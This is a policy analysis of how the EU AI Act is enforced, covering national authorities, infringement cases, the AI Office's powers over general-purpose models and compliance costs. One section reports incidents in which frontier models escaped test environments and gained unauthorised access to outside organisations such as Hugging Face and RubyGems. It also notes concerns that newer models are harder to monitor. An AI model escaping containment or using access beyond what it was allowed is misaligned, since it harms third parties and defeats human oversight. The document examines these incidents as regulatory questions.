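When a biometric system meant for the police or immigration officials needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority has to act as the notified body. From December 2027, a country without a market surveillance authority would have nobody to certify such a system. This would protect the public from untested systems only if the police waited for a certificate, and the country would also lack the authority responsible for checking that they had.

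Even in well-prepared countries, a queue of applications could form in 2028. Notified bodies that use the temporary permission to assess AI in products must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028, but the amended article sets no deadline for authorities to decide. If most bodies apply close to the January date, authorities will have about six months to assess them before the duties for AI in products begin on 2 August. Authorities must also check each body's competence against a new list of codes for types of AI, so approval for one type does not automatically cover another.

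The EU has already had a queue for assessing medical devices. Too few notified bodies had approval under its 2017 medical devices law, and in 2023 it gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move existing products to the new rules. A queue for AI is only a forecast, but it is better supported than the forecast that companies will move to lenient countries, because many of the same notified bodies will have to assess AI systems.

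### Taking governments to court

When a member state ignores an EU law, the Commission can open an infringement procedure. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which sets out the suspected breach and usually gives the government two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which formally states that the country is breaking the law and sets another deadline. After that, the Commission may take the state to the Court of Justice.

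When the Commission wins a case against a member state at the Court of Justice of the European Union, the state is not normally fined. According to the Court's press releases, the state must comply with the judgment, and the Commission has to bring a second action to seek financial penalties if it does not. The exception concerns directives, the EU laws that national parliaments must turn into their own legislation. If a government fails to notify the Commission of that legislation, the Court can impose penalties in its first judgment. The AI Act is a regulation, which binds companies directly, so the Commission has to use the slower process against governments.

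The European Commission's *June infringements package* (2026), a list of that month's decisions, shows how slowly cases can move. Spain lost a case about nitrates in water in March 2024, but the Commission did not send the letter that precedes a request for fines until June 2026. In a case about access to justice in environmental matters, it sent Austria another reasoned opinion almost twelve years after the first letter. But many disputes end early. The Commission closed 59 cases that month because the governments had solved the problem.

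The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It required each state to name a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024 and give it enforcement powers, including penalties. On 24 April, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to six states (European Commission, *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia to designate*, 2024). Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had no coordinator, while Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal had named one but not given it the necessary powers (Lacourt, *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states*, 2024).

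A year later the Commission was still dealing with most of them. On 7 May 2025 it decided to take Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to court, as Euronews reported, and sent Bulgaria a reasoned opinion the same day, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. Estonia and Slovakia, two of the six governments that had received the first letters, were no longer on the list, presumably because they had complied.

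CDE Almería's *The Commission takes five countries to the CJEU for failing to comply*, from a Spanish centre for EU documentation, gives the dates of each step. Spain received its letter on 25 July 2024 and its reasoned opinion on 16 December. After deciding to go to court, the Commission took seven months to file the case, on 17 December 2025. According to EUR-Lex's *Case C-841/25* (2026), the notice of that action, Spain had a coordinator but had not given it the required powers or set penalties, and did not dispute this. Even so, the case took 22 months from the missed deadline to reach the Court.

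The Commission has been far slower with the EU's rules on products linked to deforestation. On 19 November 2026 it sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over the authorities that enforce them, as EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports. Bulgaria had named authorities for every product covered except rubber. The other three had not named their authorities, had not notified the Commission of them, or both.

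| Law | Deadline for naming authorities | First letters | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | 24 April 2024, to six states | About 2 months |
| Deforestation rules | 30 December 2023 | 19 November 2026, to four states | Almost 3 years |
| AI Act | 2 August 2025 | None known by early December 2026 | 16 months so far |

The Commission warns on its page about the AI Act's authorities that it "may launch" a procedure against states that missed the deadline, but it does not appear to have announced one. Sixteen months without an announcement is long compared with the DSA but short compared with the deforestation rules. As with the AI Act, the EU had postponed the main duties under the deforestation rules, which suggests that the Commission considers missing authorities less urgent when the duties they would enforce have been delayed. That reasoning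 covers only part of the AI Act, since its bans and transparency duties already apply. The Commission may also have found it awkward to sue governments for being late while its own guidelines were overdue.

If the Commission sent its first letters in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did against Spain, the cases would reach the Court in mid-2028, about half a year after the duties for hiring software begin. Any fine would come years after that. Infringement letters could still push a government to act if it only needs to give a bill more priority, but the Commission doesn't apply that pressure until it sends them.

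The countries that fall behind also seem to vary from law to law. Cyprus was included in the DSA referral but was among the first to name both authorities for the AI Act. Malta has named its AI authorities but still received a letter about the deforestation law. Poland and Bulgaria, however, have been late with all three laws. Spain's AI agency was still waiting for its own law in June 2026, so Spain risks repeating the problem in its DSA case, where a well-known supervisor lacked full legal powers.

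### Joint work and central enforcement

National authorities can investigate jointly with each other or with the Commission, so a country with three specialists could use the findings of one with thirty. Under Article 74, these joint investigations are meant for categories of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two countries, so they will be more useful in 2028 than they are now. Each participating country also needs an authority to take part, so joint investigations can help countries with weak authorities but not those without one.

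The AI Board has one representative from each member state, with the AI Office and the EU's own data protection supervisor as observers. Marcelin describes its tasks as advising and coordinating, such as spreading expertise and helping authorities to cooperate. The Board can discuss whether an "engagement" score counts as emotion recognition, and national authorities would take a shared view seriously, but it cannot order an authority to open a case or raise a fine. The European Data Protection Board had some power to make Ireland's regulator do both, and big cases still took more than four years.

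Uuk reports that the AI Board, at its meeting on 18 November 2026, adopted rules for an elected chair who will serve for two years. This should give the Board steadier leadership, though its powers stay the same. At present, the Board may be most useful as a source of peer pressure, because a government's representative who has nothing to report on market surveillance has to admit it in front of the others.

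More central enforcement would bypass the missing authorities. The AI Omnibus moved in this direction by giving the AI Office sole charge of some AI systems, and people in Bulgaria can complain to the office directly about those systems. But the transfer mostly covers the companies that provide them. If a Bulgarian call centre used a large American company's general chatbot to rate its workers' moods, Bulgaria would still be responsible for supervising the call centre. The AI Office also relies on national authorities for access to public bodies' data, and a national authority can refer a suspected breach only through its country's single point of contact.

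Some experts want to go further and create a new EU agency to make the existing digital rules work in practice, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (September 2026). An agency could hire scarce specialists once instead of 27 times and give companies one interpretation to follow. However, it would need new legislation and a budget, so it could hardly be ready by December 2027. It would also have to judge a school's admissions software in Estonia and a welfare office's software in Portugal, where knowledge of local law and language matters more than knowledge of large models. The GDPR cases also show that a single office can become a bottleneck even when it has the right powers.

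The EU could make a more modest fix by copying the default that the AI Omnibus created for approving testing firms. If a government had not named a regulator, its data protection authority would enforce the bans and supervise the Annex III uses that have no regulator of their own. National law would still have to provide funding and some of the powers, and several governments would object to the EU choosing for them. But workers in countries that missed the deadline would at least know where to send a complaint.

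## Is the AI Office enforcing the rules for the most capable models?

National gaps matter much less for general-purpose AI models, because the AI Office supervises their providers for the whole EU. The rules for these models also took effect on schedule. Providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, so late standards and missing national authorities cannot excuse weak enforcement here. By early December 2026 the AI Office had questioned dozens of companies but had not announced any model tests, orders to change a model, or fines.

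### Duties with few details

The basic duties for general-purpose models, such as those on documentation and copyright, are lighter for some providers. A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The extra time matters less each month because developers replace their models quickly.

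The extra duties for systemic risk concern large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the training threshold for systemic risk.

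The Act requires these companies to test their models and reduce the risks, but does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, published only weeks before the duties began, answers some of these questions.

### The Code of Practice

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework that sets out which risks it would consider unacceptable and how it would respond to them. It also agrees to send the AI Office a report on each new model before release and, in most cases, to let independent evaluators test the model. It must report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure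 and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, contained about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused in July, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. (A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories.)

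Meta has the same duties under the Act as OpenAI. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider can sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. Signing changes how a provider proves compliance. With a signatory, the AI Office mainly checks whether the company does what it promised. A company that hasn't signed must explain its own methods and show that they are good enough, and it can expect more questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

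Signing had another advantage in the first year, which ended in August 2026. The Commission promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they were acting in good faith but had not yet carried out all of them.

The code is voluntary, so the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act itself. But a signatory that misses the code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack would struggle to argue that it had reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

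### From a letter to a fine

The AI Office has five main powers over model providers, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

1. It can request information. If a company does not answer the first letter, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A false answer can also lead to a fine.
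2. It can evaluate a model, either because the documents do not settle whether the provider complies or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The provider must give access.
3. It can order a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
4. It can order the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
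5. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is broad. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that run it. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, and more. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, because a provider that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them.

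Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can see the evidence, though its outside lawyers and experts see more of the confidential material than its own staff do. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

The Commission can use the powers out of order. In an urgent case it can take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs both a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest.

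Withdrawing a model from the market works best when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can cut off European customers. It is of little use once a developer has published the model's weights, because the provider cannot remove copies that other people have downloaded.

### The first requests

Accounts of the AI Office's first requests give dates from 24 August to 1 September 2026, but all almost certainly describe the same letters. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the office sent them on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Euractiv reported them two days later. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, which explains the 29 August date in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The Commission confirmed the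 requests to the news agency AFP on 1 September, and The Star published AFP's report as *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) instead reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training.

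The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so this duty is one of the easiest to enforce. The Commission still had to write to more than 30 companies a year after the duty began, which suggests that many did not take it seriously while they could not be fined.

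The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies secure their models, including against theft by people or by an AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the advice they receive
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

In October, Virkkunen told European news agencies that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. It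 isn't clear whether these were new requests. Virkkunen listed the same three subjects as in August, so the October reports may simply have identified some recipients of the earlier letters.

The Commission's questions in November were more pointed. Uuk reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

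These are better questions than the ones about general practice because the answers can be checked against what investigators later find. If a company reports two incidents and investigators find four, it has given false information, which is itself a breach. Still, a request for information is only a preliminary step. Several headlines use the word "investigating", which is accurate in the ordinary sense, but the Commission has not announced formal proceedings against either company.

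### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a restricted test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

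Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks including loss of control, so the rules seem meant for cases like these, but these happened during testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for such work. Huxiu points out that the other definitions lead to the same result, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. A model that has never been released therefore has no provider to whom the duties could apply.

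The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". There are decent arguments for this. A duty to find and reduce a model's risks would make little sense if it began only at release, after the most useful time to do so has passed. The Act's preamble also refers to managing systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. But the preamble cannot override an exclusion in the articles, and a court might decide that the lifecycle duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market.

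The Commission has other arguments if that one fails:

- Testing in real-world conditions does not benefit from the exclusion. An agent inside another company's servers is certainly in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An accident hardly fits that definition.
- The preamble treats a model that a company uses internally as being on the market, unless the use is purely internal and leaves the rights of people in the EU unaffected. If an agent reached Europeans' personal data, the company could not easily rely on this exception.
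- One of the models may already have been on sale. Stan reported that the two OpenAI models included the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was offering Sol in Europe at the time, it already had duties for that model. It could reply that the version under test was a different one.

The outcome could therefore depend on facts only the companies know, such as which version of a model was running and what it reached. That may be why the November questions covered where incidents had affected the EU.

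Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that opinions differ on how the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origins in product law, which is built around the moment of sale. That approach suits a lift better than a hiring tool or an AI agent. An agent with internet access can do harm while it is still being tested, whereas a lift cannot injure anyone until it is installed.

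An incident from May 2026 may force the Commission to defend its reading of the Act. Soares reports that OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required. If the Act required a report, it must cover at least some incidents in testing. OpenAI could argue that the model was exempt, or that the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May. The Commission could reply to the second point that the failure to report continued into August. A decision either way would be more useful than another round of letters, because every laboratory would learn whether it has to report such incidents.

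Even if the Act does apply, the AI Office's strongest powers are poorly suited to a model that is not yet on sale. The Commission cannot withdraw such a model from the market. It could keep the finished model off the market until the provider deals with the cause of the incident, which would hurt a company that has spent heavily on training. However, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned in the same article that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and switched to another. He would prefer regulators to specify what they may demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem.

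Changing the law would be cleaner. The EU could extend the duties on systemic risk to any model above the training threshold, whether or not it is on sale. Huxiu notes that a law in Illinois already lists development among the activities it covers, though the main disclosure duties there and in California still begin when a company deploys its model. The EU would also face a difficulty that the states do not, because most of the testing happens in the United States and the Commission's authority over an American company depends on a sale in the EU. Without a sale, the Commission would need another link to the EU, such as harm to systems in Europe.

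### Chatbots and platforms under the AI Office

The AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models. The original Act let it supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, without excluding national authorities. Since the AI Omnibus, the European Commission's *Article 75* has made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems, including when one company develops the model and another in the same group develops the system. The Office also took over supervision of the AI of very large platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

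Besides AI in Annex I products and critical infrastructure, national authorities keep systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, according to RGPD's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance*. Some examples show where the line runs:

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models | AI Office |
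| A start-up's chatbot built on an OpenAI model | National authority |
| AI that ranks posts on a very large social network | AI Office |
| Diagnostic software that a developer builds on its own model and sells as a medical device | National authority |
| A safety component for a power grid, built on the provider's own model | National authority |

One advantage of this arrangement is that handling a complaint about whether ChatGPT tells people they are talking to a machine no longer depends on whether Bulgaria or Denmark has an authority. One office oversees both the model and the product built on it, and can trace a fault in the product back to the model.

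For example, under the new ban on nudification, the AI Office would have to decide whether xAI's safeguards were reasonable if its chatbot Grok again produced sexualised images of real people. The case would fall to the Office because xAI builds Grok on its own model and Grok is also part of the social network X. But the Office's procedures for such cases were still a draft on 19 November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The equivalent rules for models were in place within days of the Office's powers over them. The institute supported most of the draft but wanted better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

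Two teams inside the Commission may also examine the same product. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who considers the Digital Services Act the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but thinks the AI Act is needed to cover how OpenAI builds the model. She wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. Otherwise, OpenAI could receive two sets of questions about ChatGPT, and both teams might neglect a risk that each assumed the other was handling.

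From December 2027, the AI Office will also have to enforce the high-risk duties for the systems it supervises. If Google sold a recruitment tool built on Gemini, the AI Office, not the Bundesnetzagentur, would supervise it. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for that too, though it may delegate the work to a notified body.

### About forty people

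The unit responsible for AI safety is small for all this work. Stan put it at 36 people in July 2026, and the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, at about 40 in September. The unit may not have grown between those dates, because a reply from Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, already gave a number above 40 before August. The counts may include different people, such as administrators or staff who had not yet started. The whole AI Office has more than 140 employees, but many of them do other work, such as promoting the use of AI.

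Virkkunen says most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity skills are relevant to the recent incidents, but it is unclear from her description how many of the staff know about biological weapons or the training of large models.

The unit's forty people can read the answers to a few dozen letters, but they probably cannot thoroughly evaluate several models at once, because each new release needs fresh tests and they also have to read incident reports. The office now receives tips through a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build on general-purpose models. Whistleblowers could be the most valuable source, because only employees are likely to know about an incident that a company has kept quiet.

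The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve two years at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can alert the office to a systemic risk, which allows the office to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page does not mention a formal alert.

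The Commission can appoint members of the panel without a tender to evaluate a model. When it picks outside evaluators, though, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. The rule protects independence, but AI companies are the main customers for this kind of testing, so it also counts against many of the most experienced evaluators.

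### The critics and the Commission's defence

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who is an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to her party. After the summer's incidents, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to a POLITICO report cited by Uuk, Voss thinks the Commission works too slowly for a technology that changes this fast. He also complained that it has neglected the question of who pays for damage caused by AI. The Hugging Face case strengthens that complaint, because even a record fine would go to the EU, and the company that was broken into would get nothing.

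Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares, by contrast, that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs, and that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and expertise. His explanation is the more convincing one for models already on the market, given what the office can legally demand from them, but less so for models still in testing, where its powers are in doubt.

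In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, which two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed. According to Uuk, the signatories asked the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about how much computing power a company used or how a model did in its safety tests.

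This objection is about the system's design. A company counts its own training calculations to decide whether its model passes the threshold, runs most of the safety tests itself and judges whether an incident is serious enough to report. The AI Office then reads the results. The hiring tool has a similar weakness, since its seller assesses it, but an applicant or an equality body can at least notice unfair rejections. Hardly anyone outside the company can tell that a model misbehaved in a test. The OpenAI incident in May is an example of what is missed when nobody checks.

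The Commission replies that the law is sufficient and says it has begun to use it. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, a spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. In Dublin the next month, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). She has also suggested that some warnings from AI companies could be marketing, but said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not release it.

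The Commission can fairly defend its speed, and four months without a fine under the AI Act is not a sign of failure. It sent its first letters three weeks after it gained its powers and sent the two companies more specific follow-up questions in the autumn. It has to gather evidence before it can fine anyone, and a hasty decision that a court later struck down would weaken later cases. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

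The claim to have "everything in place" is harder to defend when the office's jurisdiction over testing is in dispute and some of its procedures are still in draft. A timetable like the one for X would also be too slow for AI models, because a fine would come in 2028, by which time the provider would probably have replaced the model several times. An interim order to keep a model off the market would be much faster, but it requires a provisional finding that the provider broke the Act. To make that finding, the Commission must either rely on documents that the provider wrote or test the model itself.

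## What does it cost a company to comply?

No company has yet had to pay the full cost of complying with the AI Act, because the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Most cost figures are therefore forecasts, and the best-known ones date from 2021, when the Act was still a draft. For the EU as a whole, they range from €100 million a year to more than €10 billion, although they all draw on the same research.

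The cost to the provider of a high-risk system has four parts:

- It needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for building and monitoring its products. This is mostly a one-off cost, and the company can use the same system for all its products.
- Each AI system then needs its own work, such as checking the data and writing technical documentation.
- Some AI systems need an assessment by a notified body, which charges a fee.
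- The company also pays for not knowing what the rules will require. It may hire lawyers, repeat tests or hold back a product.

### The forecasts of 2021

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues produced the original estimates of compliance costs for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, priced the working time at €32 an hour, and added purchases such as security tests.

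| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the system's development cost. Certification by a notified body would add €16,800 to €23,000. A company that started without a quality management system and chose to have a full one certified would pay €193,000 to €330,000 upfront and €71,400 a year after that.

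These figures are rough. Most of the experts who discussed the certification estimates at a workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The estimates leave out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants and the sales a company loses while it waits for a certificate. The quality management figures came mainly from one person, a health software expert at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees.

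The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gave a much lower estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The Commission counted only the first three requirements in the table, which come to €10,780. It assumed that any competent company already tests its product for accuracy, and that the user pays for human oversight. It then took off about a third for other work companies would do anyway. For the whole EU, the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus the cost of checking compliance.

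### €31 billion or €2.4 billion

That July, Mueller published a far larger estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, with €10.9 billion of the cost falling in 2025 alone. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, replied in September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had misused its numbers and that his figures were "grossly exaggerated".

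The study's tables explain the gap. In their fast-growth scenario, Renda and colleagues expected €182 billion of AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. Seventeen per cent of that is about €31 billion, but that would be the cost only if every AI system, including spam filters, had to meet all the high-risk duties. If only 10% of systems are high-risk, as the study assumed, the cost falls to €3.1 billion. Subtracting the cost of work that careful companies would do anyway leaves €2.4 billion.

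The same steps for 2025 alone, when the study expected €66 billion of investment, look like this:

| Share of AI systems that are high-risk | Extra cost as a share of development cost | EU total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | €11.4 billion |
| 35% | 17% | €4.0 billion |
| 10% | 17% | €1.1 billion |
| 10% | 11% | €0.7 billion |
| 5–15% (the Commission) | 4–5% | €0.1–0.5 billion |

The cost estimate depends most on the share of systems that are high-risk. Mueller calculated that high-risk sectors made up about 35% of the economy, but the Act covers particular uses within a sector. A school's exam-marking software is high-risk, for example, but its timetable software is not. CEPS was therefore right to reject the €31 billion estimate. The figure still appears in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites research from 2025.

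The 10% share of high-risk systems was also a guess, as CEPS acknowledged. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI applied the draft Act's rules to 106 AI systems used by companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and found the classification of another 40% unclear. A share of 18% would nearly double the study's total cost estimate. The study's forecasts of AI investment also predate ChatGPT.

Mueller had a better case on quality management systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said it would be "misleading" to count the cost of such systems because most AI companies already had one. That is plausible for makers of medical devices, but Renda and colleagues expected small companies to be less likely to have one. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), accompanying the AI Omnibus proposal, assumes that up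 to 7,425 companies might provide high-risk AI systems. If half of them had to spend €80,000 each on quality management, the one-off cost would be about €300 million, as much as the middle of the Commission's range for a whole year.

Mueller also wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS suspected that he had added the study's highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. Those costs are for a firm with 100 employees, but Tech Monitor reports that Mueller meant firms with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a firm of 50 without a quality management system, the study's figure for the first year is €216,000 to €319,000. Mueller's figure was too high, but by much less than his total for the EU was.

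### A 20-person firm and a large company

Suppose a firm with 20 employees and a large company each sell one CV-ranking tool that cost €170,000 to build. The small firm has no quality management system, while the large one already has quality and security systems and people to run them. Neither needs a notified body.

The table applies the study's figures to both. For small firms, Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and let the other half rise with the number of employees, up to 100. They published no formula for larger companies, so the second column uses their figures for a 100-person company that only has to upgrade its system. A multinational would probably pay more, since it has more departments to coordinate.

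| First-year cost | 20-person firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €48,000–96,000 | €5,000 |
| Information security system | €18,000 | Already in place |
| Staff training and documents on procedures | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| Documents to prove that the tool complies | €6,000–18,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| One person to maintain the system | €62,000 | Already employed |
| Data, records, user information and accuracy of the tool | €22,000 | €22,000 |
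| Total | €158,000–218,000 | €41,000–61,000 |

The small firm pays three or four times as much. If its turnover is €2 million, compliance in the first year costs 8% to 11% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the cost is less than 0.01%.

Most of the small firm's compliance cost comes from setting up procedures and bringing in a specialist. With both in place, a second tool would cost it only about €28,000 to €40,000. The Act is therefore hardest on firms that have a single high-risk product, as many start-ups do. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated AI altogether.

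The specialist's cost is the largest uncertainty in the example. The study assumes a full-time post, which is a lot for a firm of 20. If half a post is enough, the cost falls by €31,000. But the study's wage comes to only €62,400 a year, and a firm that has to pay twice as much per hour would spend that same amount on a half-time specialist.

Certification would add another €50,000 to €72,000 for a small firm if its product needed a notified body. A maker of medical devices already pays for much of this under its own product law, so its extra cost should be lower. The AI Omnibus may reduce that cost further, because the Commission must now ask for standards that cover both the AI Act and the relevant product law, so that a manufacturer can follow one set, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

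### Reliefs for smaller firms

The Commission decided in 2021 not to exempt small firms from the high-risk duties, because a small software company can affect millions of people. A biased ranking does the same harm to an applicant whether 20 people or 20,000 work for the company that made it. The Act makes compliance cheaper for small firms instead:

- They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.
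- Their quality management can be in proportion to their size.
- Notified bodies must take their size into account when setting fees.
- They have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, normally free of charge.
- Their maximum fines are lower.

The AI Omnibus extended most of this to "small mid-caps", which according to Orrick are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

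The simplified form would save little. The Commission estimated that it would save a small mid-cap €2,000 per high-risk system. For the 20-person firm above, the same saving would be about 1% of the bill. Lighter quality management could save far more because it affects the largest set-up cost, but the Commission did not estimate how much. That saving will depend on how much an authority lets a small firm leave out.

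Regulatory sandboxes, where a firm can ask an authority about its tool before selling it, could reduce the cost of uncertainty. But member states have until August 2027 to open one, only four months before the duties for hiring software begin in December. Testing a product and acting on the advice could easily take longer. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* reports that the Commission also planned an EU-wide sandbox for 2028, which is too late to help firms meet the December deadline. Spain opened a sandbox early, but it accepted only a dozen systems in its first round, so most firms will have to manage without one.

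### The savings claimed for the AI Omnibus

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, it expected the changes to save €297 million to €433 million a year, nearly all of it from two items.

The largest promised saving, €223 million, was to come from removing companies' duty to make their staff AI-literate. The Commission assumed that 222,750 companies in the EU use AI and, with little basis, that the duty costs each of them up to €1,000 a year. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that Parliament and the Council made the duty lighter but kept it binding. A firm that already trains its staff may save nothing, so more than half of the promised savings are now in doubt.

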